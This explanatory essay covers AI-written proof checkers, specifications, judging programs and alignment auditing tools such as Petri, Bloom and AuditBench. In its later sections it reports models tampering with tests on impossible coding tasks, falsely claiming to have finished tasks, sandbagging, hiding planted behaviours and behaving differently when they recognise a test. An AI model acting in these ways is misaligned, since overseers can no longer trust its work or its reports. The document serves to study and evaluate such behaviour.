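Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false proof. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. This comes close to what Barstad wanted, an AI-written checking tool that people can rely on without trusting the AI. They don't have to trust Claude because Lean's older kernel checked the proof about con-leche. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler that builds con-leche. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to make a second version, con-ron, in another programming language.

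Some people worried that an AI might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being explicitly told to.

### What people had to read in the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and these points govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. They had checked four things:

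1. The Lean statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one.
4. The proof is valid.

Software could do nearly all the work for the last three. For the third, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, using definitions from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. This comparison matters because Lean lets an author redefine basic ideas. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could change the meaning of the whole numbers and then "prove" something that only looks like a famous theorem.

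For the fourth, volunteers ran several independent checkers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, written with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted it.

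The first check needed people. In ordinary mathematical notation, Mathlib's statement comes to this:

If ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} and *s* ≠ 1, then Re(*s*) = 1/2.

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a person has to read to trust the whole release, which also proves some related theorems. It shows that deleting the clause about negative even numbers would make the statement false, because the zeta function is zero at −2.

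The first version of the statement omitted the clause *s* ≠ 1, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. If that value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false and would not have expressed the Riemann hypothesis. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission did no harm. But Lean had accepted the statement as well formed, and two mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, had to point out the problem.

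Those twenty lines rely on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so that definition has to be right too. Mathlib's definitions have had years of use and expert review, but other AI-written proofs rely on definitions that have had much less. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the post by Buzzard that set out the four checks, discusses a proof of the classification of finite simple groups by the company Axiom. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

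Sometimes the Lean code does not state the result that readers care about. Xena found this in about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and some of that code proves only intermediate results. A Lean proof may also follow a different argument from the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Lean theorem can still be correct in such cases, but the check doesn't cover the paper's argument.

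### When an AI also writes the specification

Mathematicians have been stating the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years, so many people could recognise a wrong version. Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes systems in which an AI turns a person's request into a formal specification, writes code to meet it, and proves that it does. The proof shows only that the code meets the specification, which may omit something the person wanted. For example, an AI could prove that an image parser never writes outside its memory, but the proof would also hold for a parser that rejects every file. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the extreme example of a specification that requires only that "true" be true, which every program satisfies.

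Buzzard's reassurance about the finite simple groups doesn't help much here. A mistake in the definitions of a known theorem will often make the theorem impossible to prove, but an AI that writes both the code and the specification can change either one until they match.

AI-written specifications, like AI-written tests, can copy mistakes in the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models with faulty programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was free of syntax errors and consistent with the requirements. Some faulty programs passed verification. In over half of these cases, the model had followed the faulty code and specified the wrong behaviour. In the rest, the specification was too weak to catch the fault. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model named, the share that followed the faulty code was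 82%.

People can test a specification much as they test a fuzzer, by giving it cases with known answers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) did this with 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. For one program, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several different specifications, and the verifier accepted the code each time, but example tests showed that some of the specifications were wrong. The researchers also added claims that should be impossible to prove, and counted it as an error if the verifier accepted one. For the tax program, someone who knows no formal language could supply two such cases: an income of 30,000 must give 4,000, and must not give 6,000. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites another study in which running specifications on examples caught errors that an AI reviewer missed.

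A specification copied from the code can still help find errors if someone questions the behavior it reveals. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice its rules are whatever CPython, the standard program for running it, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before the AI tried to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, the project had accepted copies of 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and had produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways for ordinary Python code to crash CPython or corrupt its memory. A faithful copy includes the code's faults, but the work on proofs uncovered them because a proof has to cover every unusual case.

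Proofs are easiest to audit when the property is simple and applies to many programs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and had found bugs that people had missed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz and the proofs run to 180 million lines. Nobody needs to read them all if the top-level theorem statements are short and people understand them. If many libraries share a statement, an expert can check it once for all of them. A shared statement would not be enough to rule out most of curl's 2026 vulnerabilities, because somebody would first have to write down what curl should do in each situation.

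## Replacing AI judges with programs that an AI writes

Nobody has a precise specification for a good essay or a helpful reply, yet AI developers need to grade enormous numbers of them. They mostly use an *AI judge*, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two, and they use its verdicts to compare models and train new ones. But AI judges have well-known biases. They may favour answers that are longer, have more decorative formatting or cite references, even fake ones. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-14B changed its choice in 40% of cases when the two answers were swapped, and OLMo-2-13B did so in 94%.

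A *judging program* is ordinary code, written by an AI, that scores answers in place of an AI judge. Grading is a direct test of asking for tools instead of verdicts, because the same AI can either grade each answer itself or write code that grades them all.

### One model as judge and as programmer

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) made this comparison with GPT-5.5 in *ExecRubrics*. They gave the model one-sentence descriptions of qualities such as clarity, and it wrote a Python function to score each quality. Separately, GPT-5.5 read the answers and chose between them itself. The table shows how often each method picked the answer the dataset marks as better. Guessing would be right about half the time.

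| Answers compared | Pairs | GPT-5.5 as judge | GPT-5.5's best programs | Smaller AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 255 | 64% | 53% | 52% |
| General requests | 300 | 79% | 74% | 62% |
| Arguments | 94 | 90% | 82% | 76% |

On all three datasets, GPT-5.5 was a better judge than the programs it wrote, and on medical advice those programs did little better than guessing. The programs beat the smaller judge, Qwen3-30B, but that judge had to answer yes or no about each quality. An even smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reached 90% on the arguments when it could give scores from 1 to 10. Programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 91% on the arguments but no more than 51% on medical advice.

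This is a shortened version of the function that GPT-5.5 wrote for cogency, meaning how well an argument's reasons support its conclusion:

```python
LINKS       = ["because", "since", "therefore", "thus", "so"]
CONCLUSIONS = ["therefore", "thus", "so", "should", "must"]
PREMISES    = ["because", "since", "as", "study", "data", "according to"]
EVIDENCE    = ["study", "data", "evidence", "according to"]
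OBJECTIONS  = ["however", "although", "but", "critics"]

def found(phrases, text):              # how many of the phrases appear
    return sum(phrase in text for phrase in phrases)

def score_cogency(topic_words, answer):
    text = answer.lower()
    premises = found(PREMISES, text)
    score = 0
    if len(text.split()) >= 40: score += 1
    score += 2 if found(CONCLUSIONS, text) else -2
    score += min(premises, 2) if premises else -1.5
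    score += min(found(LINKS, text), 2)
    if found(EVIDENCE, text): score += 1
    if found(OBJECTIONS, text): score += 1
    on_topic = found(topic_words, text) / len(topic_words) >= 0.35
    score += 1 if on_topic else -2
    return max(0, min(score, 10))
```

Suppose the question is whether a city should ban cars, so the topic words are "city" and "cars". This answer scores 10 out of 10, both here and in GPT-5.5's full version:

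> Cars are purple because a study of soup found that Tuesday is heavier than cheese. However, critics of the city prefer spoons, and according to the moon, data can swim. Therefore every trumpet should apologise to the nearest potato, since umbrellas have never voted.

A sensible argument can score 0: "Cars kill forty people here each year. Removing them would save most of those lives." It has a reason and a conclusion, but none of the listed words.

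Cogency is only one of 14 qualities that GPT-5.5's programs scored for each argument, and the better argument still got the higher total in most pairs. People who argue well probably write "because" and "however" more often. Those words would stop being a sign of good argument if someone wrote answers to suit the program, or trained a model on its scores. Dhole and colleagues warn about this but did not test it.

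### How PAJAMA combines many programs

PAJAMA, a system from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses many programs to make up for the weaknesses of each one. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced it, and the 2026 paper extended it. The later version works as follows:

1. The researchers choose ten scoring criteria, such as relevance, logical coherence and concrete evidence. The 2025 version had six.
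2. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 programs for each dataset, after seeing ten pairs of answers with the better one marked. In 2025, GPT-4o wrote 52 programs for all the datasets.
3. Each program scores both answers, and the system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. If the first answer's score minus the second's is *d*, the program votes for the first when *d* > *τ*, for the second when *d* < −*τ*, and otherwise abstains. The system sets each program's threshold *τ* using up to 500 pairs with known answers.
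4. The system drops programs that do worse than guessing on those pairs, and keeps the best 8 to 21.
5. The remaining programs vote. A statistical model gives each vote a weight, which it estimates from how often the programs agree with one another. This could backfire if most of them share a mistake.
6. If the vote is close or every program abstains, an AI judge decides.

The programs are much cheaper than using an AI judge. Huang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their 52 programs cost about five cents to write, while having GPT-4o grade the same datasets would have cost between $133 and $300. In 2026, a set of 80 programs cost about $7, compared with roughly $300 to $360 for GPT-4 to grade 20,000 pairs.

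### PAJAMA's bias and accuracy

The 2025 paper reports that PAJAMA was 15.8 percentage points more consistent than Qwen2.5-14B as a judge, and that biased answers won 23.7 points less often. To measure this, the researchers swapped the order of two answers or altered one in a way that should not affect its quality.

| Change | Same result, AI judge | Same result, programs | Altered answer won, AI judge | Altered answer won, programs |
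|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 52.6% | 85.9% | – | – |
| Gendered wording | 43.4% | 55.6% | 4.9% | 15.5% |
| Decorative formatting | 53.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 27.5% |
| Unsupported references | 44.1% | 57.8% | 81.2% | 2.8% |
| Reported average | 48.4% | 64.2% | 44.0% | 20.3% |

The last column averages 15.3%, so the paper contains an error. Most of the drop in wins came from unsupported references. The researchers explain that the programs gave citations no extra weight. But adding references still changed the result in 42% of pairs, so the programs seem to have penalised references more than they ignored them.

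A program that scores each answer separately should give the same result whichever answer comes first. The 2025 version probably fell short of 100% because it counted every tie as a vote for the second answer. In the 2026 version, programs abstain on ties, and swapping the answers never changed the result.

Order swaps account for the whole of PAJAMA's advantage over Qwen2.5-14B in the 2026 tests. Averaged over five kinds of change, including order swaps, the programs' result changed in 12.1% of cases and the AI judge's in 15.6%. Without the order swaps, the programs' result changed in 15.1% of cases and the AI judge's in 9.5%. One likely reason the programs did worse on the other changes is that the new criterion for factual accuracy has the AI look for citations, names and dates, which are easy to fake.

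The programs picked the better answer in 78.1% of cases across five datasets, compared with 79.7% for OLMo-2-13B and 87.8% for Qwen2.5-14B. They graded 439 pairs a second, about 50 times as many as either model. Two of the datasets took their correct answers from GPT-4, so scores on those two partly measure agreement with another AI judge. On MultiPref, one of the two test sets labelled by people, the programs scored 72.2%, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4.1 and 68.4% for GPT-5. On PandaLM, the other, the programs scored 70.4%, while both GPT models scored about 80% or more.

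Passing uncertain cases to an AI judge helps most when the judge is weak. When OLMo-2-7B judged about a third of the pairs and programs judged the rest, accuracy was 80.0%, higher than with the programs alone or with OLMo-2-7B alone (75.0%). With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy kept rising until the model graded everything, so using programs saved time but lowered accuracy.

PAJAMA's programs are fairly reusable. Those written for one dataset lost an average of 1.6 percentage points on another, although the researchers reset the thresholds and weights using labelled examples from the new dataset.

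### Grading search results with ExecJudges

People who build search engines also need to grade huge numbers of documents by how well each one answers a query. Human graders have done this for decades at TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) used TREC's grades to test a system called ExecJudges.

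For each query, Claude Opus 5.5 writes three programs. On web-search passages, each program decides whether a passage is on the subject, contains some answer, contains an exact answer, and is mainly about the query. A fixed rule then gives the grade:

- 0 if the passage is not on the subject
- 1 if it is on the subject but has no answer
- 3 if it has an exact answer and is mainly about the query
- 2 otherwise

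The final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. For example, the query "when was the salvation army founded" brought up a passage that mentioned the organisation's name and structure but not its founding. The programs gave it 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67, so its final grade was 0, the same grade NIST gave.

One of those programs looks for a sentence with a word like "founded" and the year 1865 or 1878. Claude had to supply the years itself, so the program contains Claude's own verdict about the date. If Claude had the date wrong, the program would repeat the error on every passage.

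The next table shows how well each method agrees with NIST's graders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The AI judge is Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model than the one that wrote the programs, so the table compares different models as well as different methods. The last two columns show the results when both methods also received 16 human grades for each query.

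| Collection | Programs | AI judge | Programs, 16 grades | AI judge, 16 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Web search 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Web search 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Web search 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Web search 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Robust04 (news) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| TREC-COVID (research papers) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

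Without human grades, the programs matched the AI judge on the 2019–2021 collections, but the researchers had used those collections to develop and pilot the method. On three other test collections (web search 2022, Robust04 and TREC-COVID), the programs did significantly worse than Sonnet grading one document at a time.

The 16 human grades helped a lot, but the researchers had picked passages that covered every grade, which requires grading the passages first. When they instead used the top three passages from a simple keyword ranking, the grades made almost no difference.

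The programs fell furthest behind the AI judge on TREC-COVID and Robust04. Agichtein and colleagues point to long documents and to queries with detailed conditions, which are hard to capture by matching words. Relevant documents are also rare in Robust04, at 3.5% of those tested. On TREC-COVID, some of the gap came from rounding grades down. The researchers rounded down because early programs graded too generously, but the TREC-COVID programs were too strict. Rounding to the nearest grade would have raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.58.

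TREC's grades are mainly useful for ranking search systems. The programs' rankings of the 2019–2022 systems had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.94 with the official ones, which means they put roughly 93% to 97% of pairs of systems in the right order. But this test is fairly easy, since a crude method based on general similarity between query and passage reached 0.86 or more on two collections, even though its grades agreed poorly with NIST's. Ranking the best systems is harder. For the top ten in 2022, the programs' correlation was only 0.24 without human grades and 0.69 with 16 per query.

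Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per query, and running them required no further model calls. With 16 human grades, the AI judge cost about $0.60 per thousand web passages, so programs that cost $0.21 to write become cheaper than the judge after about 350 passages (0.21 / 0.0006).

These savings depend on writing new programs for every query. A single program for all queries had agreement of only 0.12, 0.08 and −0.09 on the 2019, 2020 and 2021 collections. That made it close to useless for search, although Barstad had hoped that general programs would leave less room for hidden errors.

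### Qualities that are hard to write as code

Code is good at checking length, format and required phrases, but much worse at recognising the same idea in different words. For the query "what is cold bridging", every ExecJudges program looked for a phrase such as "thermal bridge". One passage explained that anything in a wall that isn't insulation acts as a bridge for heat and cold. NIST gave it a 2, but the programs gave it a 0. The programs also did poorly with numbers and comparisons, such as the difference between a hotel and a motel.

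Factual accuracy is even harder to judge, because a short program contains only the facts its author puts in. Dhole and colleagues print a program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to judge the accuracy of medical advice, and it contains almost no medical facts. It adds points for cautious words, mentions of evidence and advice to see a doctor, and deducts points for contradictions, which it detects by looking for pairs of opposites such as "recommended" and "not recommended". But any answer that contains "not recommended" also contains "recommended", so the program treats a plain warning that a drug is not recommended as a contradiction.

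### Whether anyone has audited the programs

That mistake is easy to see in the code, and so is one in GPT-5.5's cogency function. It looks for "so" anywhere in the text, even inside other words, so any answer containing "person" or "also" counts as having a conclusion. Agichtein and colleagues traced the program errors they examined to particular word lists or patterns, which can't be done with an AI judge's errors.

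All four papers on judging programs present them as easy to inspect, but none reports a test of whether people could read the programs and find their errors. Dhole et al. and Agichtein et al. say they did not measure this. In the 2026 PAJAMA study, the AI coding agent Claude Code, rather than a person, inspected and repaired the programs. Its edits usefully reduced the effect of changes to an answer's content to about the level of Qwen2.5-14B. The claim that people can audit these programs is therefore inferred from the code being readable.

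It is unclear how much code people would read. One of the nine practitioners who tried AI-written checks in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) said they would read about ten lines but would rather look at the results of anything longer. A typical ExecJudges program has about 70 lines, and each query has three programs, or about 210 lines in total. Reading them is still probably less work than regrading the roughly 500 passages per query in the 2022 collection. But someone could understand every line of the cold-bridging programs and not realise what the programs would miss until they saw that passage.

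An auditor can't reliably find poor grades by comparing the three programs, either. On three test collections, the programs for a query were no more likely to disagree when their grades were poor.

Finding errors may not lead to better programs. When Claude revised its programs after seeing their mistakes on the 16 graded passages, the error rate on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but agreement with NIST's graders on all the other passages changed by less than 0.01.

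## Building tools to examine the behaviour of AI systems

People also want to know how an AI system behaves in general, not just how good its answers are. Before releasing a model, a company may want to check whether it flatters users, hides an aim from them, or deliberately does badly in tests. No tool can stop a model at the moment it becomes dishonest, the way a sanitizer stops a program when it detects an error. Somebody has to decide what dishonesty would look like, invent situations that could bring it out, and judge what the model does in them. Researchers are building tools in which AI models do much of the work in all three steps.

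### Cheating that ordinary code can catch

Cheating on programming tests is one kind of misbehaviour that comes close to having a sanitizer. Researchers give a model a programming task in which the tests contradict the instructions. If the model's program passes, the model must have broken the instructions or tampered with the tests, so a computer can detect the cheating.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from AI developers' reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished the task in 29% of samples. These rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat or lie in ordinary work, where they usually have an honest way to succeed.

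Code catches only the cruder cheating. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) ran models on 103 impossible tasks and added an AI judge to catch subtler cheating that the automatic grading missed. A model asked for a checking tool could cheat in the same way, by writing one that passes its acceptance tests but checks nothing, like the harnesses with fake target functions.

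### Transluce's plan to turn questions into programs

Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, wants to train an assistant that responds with a program when asked about a model's behaviour. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* gives the assistant three jobs: turn the question into a testable criterion, produce data that meets the criterion, and do both in a way that people have good reason to trust.

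One of its examples is *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. This is a simplified version of the check:

```python
def check_sandbagging(kind_of_task):
    tasks = write_tasks(kind_of_task, 20)                  # an AI writes these
    plain = [ask_model(task) for task in tasks]
    labelled = [ask_model("[SAFETY EVAL] " + task) for task in tasks]
    gap = average_skill(plain) - average_skill(labelled)   # an AI scores these
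    return gap > 1.5                                       # scale of 0 to 10
```

The program gives the model the same tasks with and without a label marking them as part of a safety test. If the labelled answers are clearly worse, the program reports sandbagging. The assistant suggests kinds of task for which this might happen, and a person can then run the program to check the suggestion.

This is better than a verdict because the person can argue with the definition. They might object that the program tests only the model's reaction to an obvious label, or that a gap of 1.5 could arise by chance with 20 tasks. They might also find mistakes by reading the short program. In Transluce's version, which is only an illustration, the AI scorer has instructions to score from 0 to 10, but according to a footnote, such scorers return a number between 0 and 1. On that scale the gap could never reach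 1.5, so the program would clear every model.

To train the assistant, Transluce plans to collect about 100,000 programs that describe experiments on a model, many of them adapted from published papers, and run each on about 10,000 inputs. The assistant would learn to predict the results and to find inputs that could produce a given result. Transluce says this training data can never be wrong, because even if an AI misreads a paper when it turns an experiment into code, the recorded result is still what the code produced. That is true of the program's output, but the conclusion that a model is sandbagging also depends on the AI scorer and on whether the program tests what it is meant to test.

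For that last step, the plan's target is that human evaluators rate the assistant's translations as accurate for a majority of questions. An assistant that misread two questions in five would meet this target. The plan includes no results so far and calls for a series of small experiments before any large one.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's two auditing tools are already in use. Their code is public and anyone can run them, but AI models do most of the auditing.

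Anthropic released the first of these tools, Petri, in October 2025. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Petri starts from a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to test. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an AI auditor then invents a user, writes the system prompt (standing instructions) for the model being tested, and holds a conversation with that model. The auditor also makes up the results of any tools the model uses. An AI judge then scores the conversation for qualities such as deception.

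Petri is mainly for exploring how models behave. Anthropic used it to place models in fictional organisations where they found evidence of wrongdoing, and some models tried to report it to outsiders. The researchers changed one detail at a time. Models reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act. Some reported even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A person can read those conversations to see what happened without relying on the scores.

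The second tool, Bloom, measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) used it to test how often 16 models encourage a user's delusions. The table shows each step of that test.

| Step | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | Researchers describe the behaviour and supply two real examples | People |
| 2. Understanding | An AI expands this into a longer account of how the behaviour arises | AI |
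| 3. Scenarios | An AI invents 100 situations, perhaps with a user who believes in telepathy with a pet | AI |
| 4. Conversations | An AI plays the user for five turns with the model under test | AI |
| 5. Scores | An AI reads each conversation and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10 | AI |
| 6. Rate | The program counts the share of conversations that scored 7 or more | Ordinary code |
| 7. Report | An AI summarises the results | AI |

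Bloom has no sanitizer, so an AI both chooses which situations to test and judges the results. Here the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, did every AI step. If it mistook some kind of harmful reply for kindness, it might never create a situation likely to prompt that reply, and would give the reply a low score if it came up anyway.

People can limit this by reading sample conversations before a large run, which Gupta and colleagues recommend. An auditor can also check individual scores against the saved conversations. But a conversation is weaker evidence than a reproducer, because the model may respond differently next time. When the researchers repeated each scenario five times, results often varied widely for scenarios with middling average scores.

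### Tests on models with planted behaviours

Because nobody knows how often an ordinary model is dishonest, researchers test a tool by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether the tool finds it. An auditor can test a fuzzer in a similar way by planting a fault. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models that had been given secret instructions to behave oddly. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three AI agents, one of which designs, codes and runs its own tests for a behaviour named by a researcher. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it, then had an AI investigator examine them with various tools.

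| Tool | What it had to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom | Tell altered models from normal ones, given the behaviour | 9 of 10 behaviours |
| Anthropic's test-writing agent | Tell altered models from normal ones, given the behaviour | 88% of runs |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | Bring out behaviours that nobody had named | 7 of 10 behaviours |
| Anthropic's investigator | Uncover one model's hidden goal | 13% of runs, 42% with many runs combined |
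| AuditBench investigator, chat only | Name the behaviour within ten guesses | 35.5% |
| AuditBench investigator with Petri's results | Name the behaviour within ten guesses | 30.9% |
| AuditBench investigator with the best tool | Name the behaviour within ten guesses | 58.0% |

The tools did well when told what to look for, but usually much worse otherwise. Bloom's test was especially easy, because Bloom worked from the same description of the misbehaviour that the model had been given. Its one failure was reasonable, since the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. The red-teaming agent succeeded seven times, but it also produced many suspicious conversations that a person then had to review.

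Even 58% is generous, because it counts a success when an AI classifier judged one of ten guesses to be right, and a real auditor would still have to find out which one. The best tool used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

Petri's results made the investigator slightly worse overall. They helped it identify models that give in to users who are wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues found that after reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs its questions were about ideas taken from Petri. They used Petri's first version with its standard seed instructions,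 which cover a narrow range of situations. The investigator was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might use the same evidence better.

### How often AI judges agree with people

All these tools need a judge, so researchers compare AI judges with human ones. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's scores, the highest of the models they tried. They had already adjusted the judge's instructions to fix this model's mistakes, so the correlation might be lower for a new behaviour.

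*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with breaches of research integrity, provides a larger comparison. Three people labelled each of 1,000 responses, and the majority label served as the right answer. GPT-5.5's labels matched the majority in 90.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7's in 91.5%.

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the measurement of a rare behaviour. Suppose a model deceives users in 20 of 1,000 conversations, and the judge is right 91% of the time about both deceptive and honest ones. It will flag about 18 of the 20 deceptive conversations, along with about 88 of the 980 honest ones. The reported rate would be 10.6%, when the true rate is 2%, and only about one in six flagged conversations would be deceptive. The judge is still useful for narrowing 1,000 conversations to 106 for somebody to read, but it is much less useful for estimating how often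 the model deceives users.

How people use the judge also matters. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 Petri conversations by hand. They found that an AI judge agreed with their labels more often when it scored one quality at a time than when it scored them all at once, which is Petri's default.

### Scores that depend on the set-up

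Even an accurate judge can give a misleading score if the conversation it reads doesn't represent how the target usually behaves. Slater and colleagues varied only the reading material given to Petri's auditor before it tested coding agents. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score for cheating on impossible tasks was 1.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. When the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a similar test, the score rose to 6.1. Most of this increase seems to have come from the test's short published summary, which raised scores even without the records. In another pairing, giving the auditor some real software to use as inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

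The target model was the same within each pairing. The high score shows that an auditor can lead the model to cheat, while the low score shows only that a particular auditor mostly didn't, and a clean run with a poor harness is similarly limited as evidence. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect for the other two behaviours they studied, so the size of the problem varies by behaviour.

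An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Fuzzers don't face this problem, because an image parser runs the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed models a Petri conversation and a real one, and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, Petri's would be chosen half the time. It was chosen 14% of the time with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5.

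The researchers made the tests more realistic by having the target model criticise the auditor's drafts. This raised the four figures to 23%, 26%, 7% and 6%. Scores for worrying behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5, partly because the new conversations no longer included the dramatic situations that had prompted it to take drastic action. An auditor therefore can't assume that unrealistic tests always shift a model's scores in the same direction.

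### Why errors in AI-written safety research may be hard to find

Some developers hope to go further and have AI systems do most *alignment research*, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. AIs would design the tests, run them and help decide whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Three of their reasons apply directly to AI-written checking tools.

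Training an AI to win reviewers' approval selects for mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in every 100 pieces of work, and reviewers notice 18 of them. Training removes 17 of the noticeable errors and none of the others. The work has improved, since only three errors remain, but reviewers now notice just one of the three. The share of errors they catch has fallen from 90% to a third, so a clean review is much weaker evidence that the work is correct.

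AI errors may also be unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a test for hidden plotting and names the file `scheming_test.py`, a name the model being tested can see. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

AI systems that share training data and methods may make the same mistakes. Ten studies that each suggest a model is safe would be strong evidence if their errors were independent, but they may provide little more evidence than one study if they all rely on the same wrong assumption about how models work.

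Bowkis and colleagues argue for these effects but don't measure them. Human researchers also share assumptions and seek approval, so it is unclear how much worse the problem is with AI.

### Two checkers that share a blind spot

Barstad's suggestion of having several systems build the same tool and comparing the results is a partial answer, but its value depends on how many errors the systems share. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a fault is

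0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and miss exactly the same ones, together they still miss 10%. Real checkers will usually fall between this case and full independence. For example, 5% of faults might be of a kind that every checker misses, while each checker independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each one still misses about 10% of all faults, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10.

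| Number of checkers | Faults missed, independent | Faults missed, shared blind spot | Faults missed, identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% | 10% |

If the checkers share a blind spot, adding a second one helps a good deal, but adding more hardly helps at all. An auditor who wrongly assumed that the checkers failed independently would think ten of them had made the risk negligible, when one fault in 20 was still getting through.

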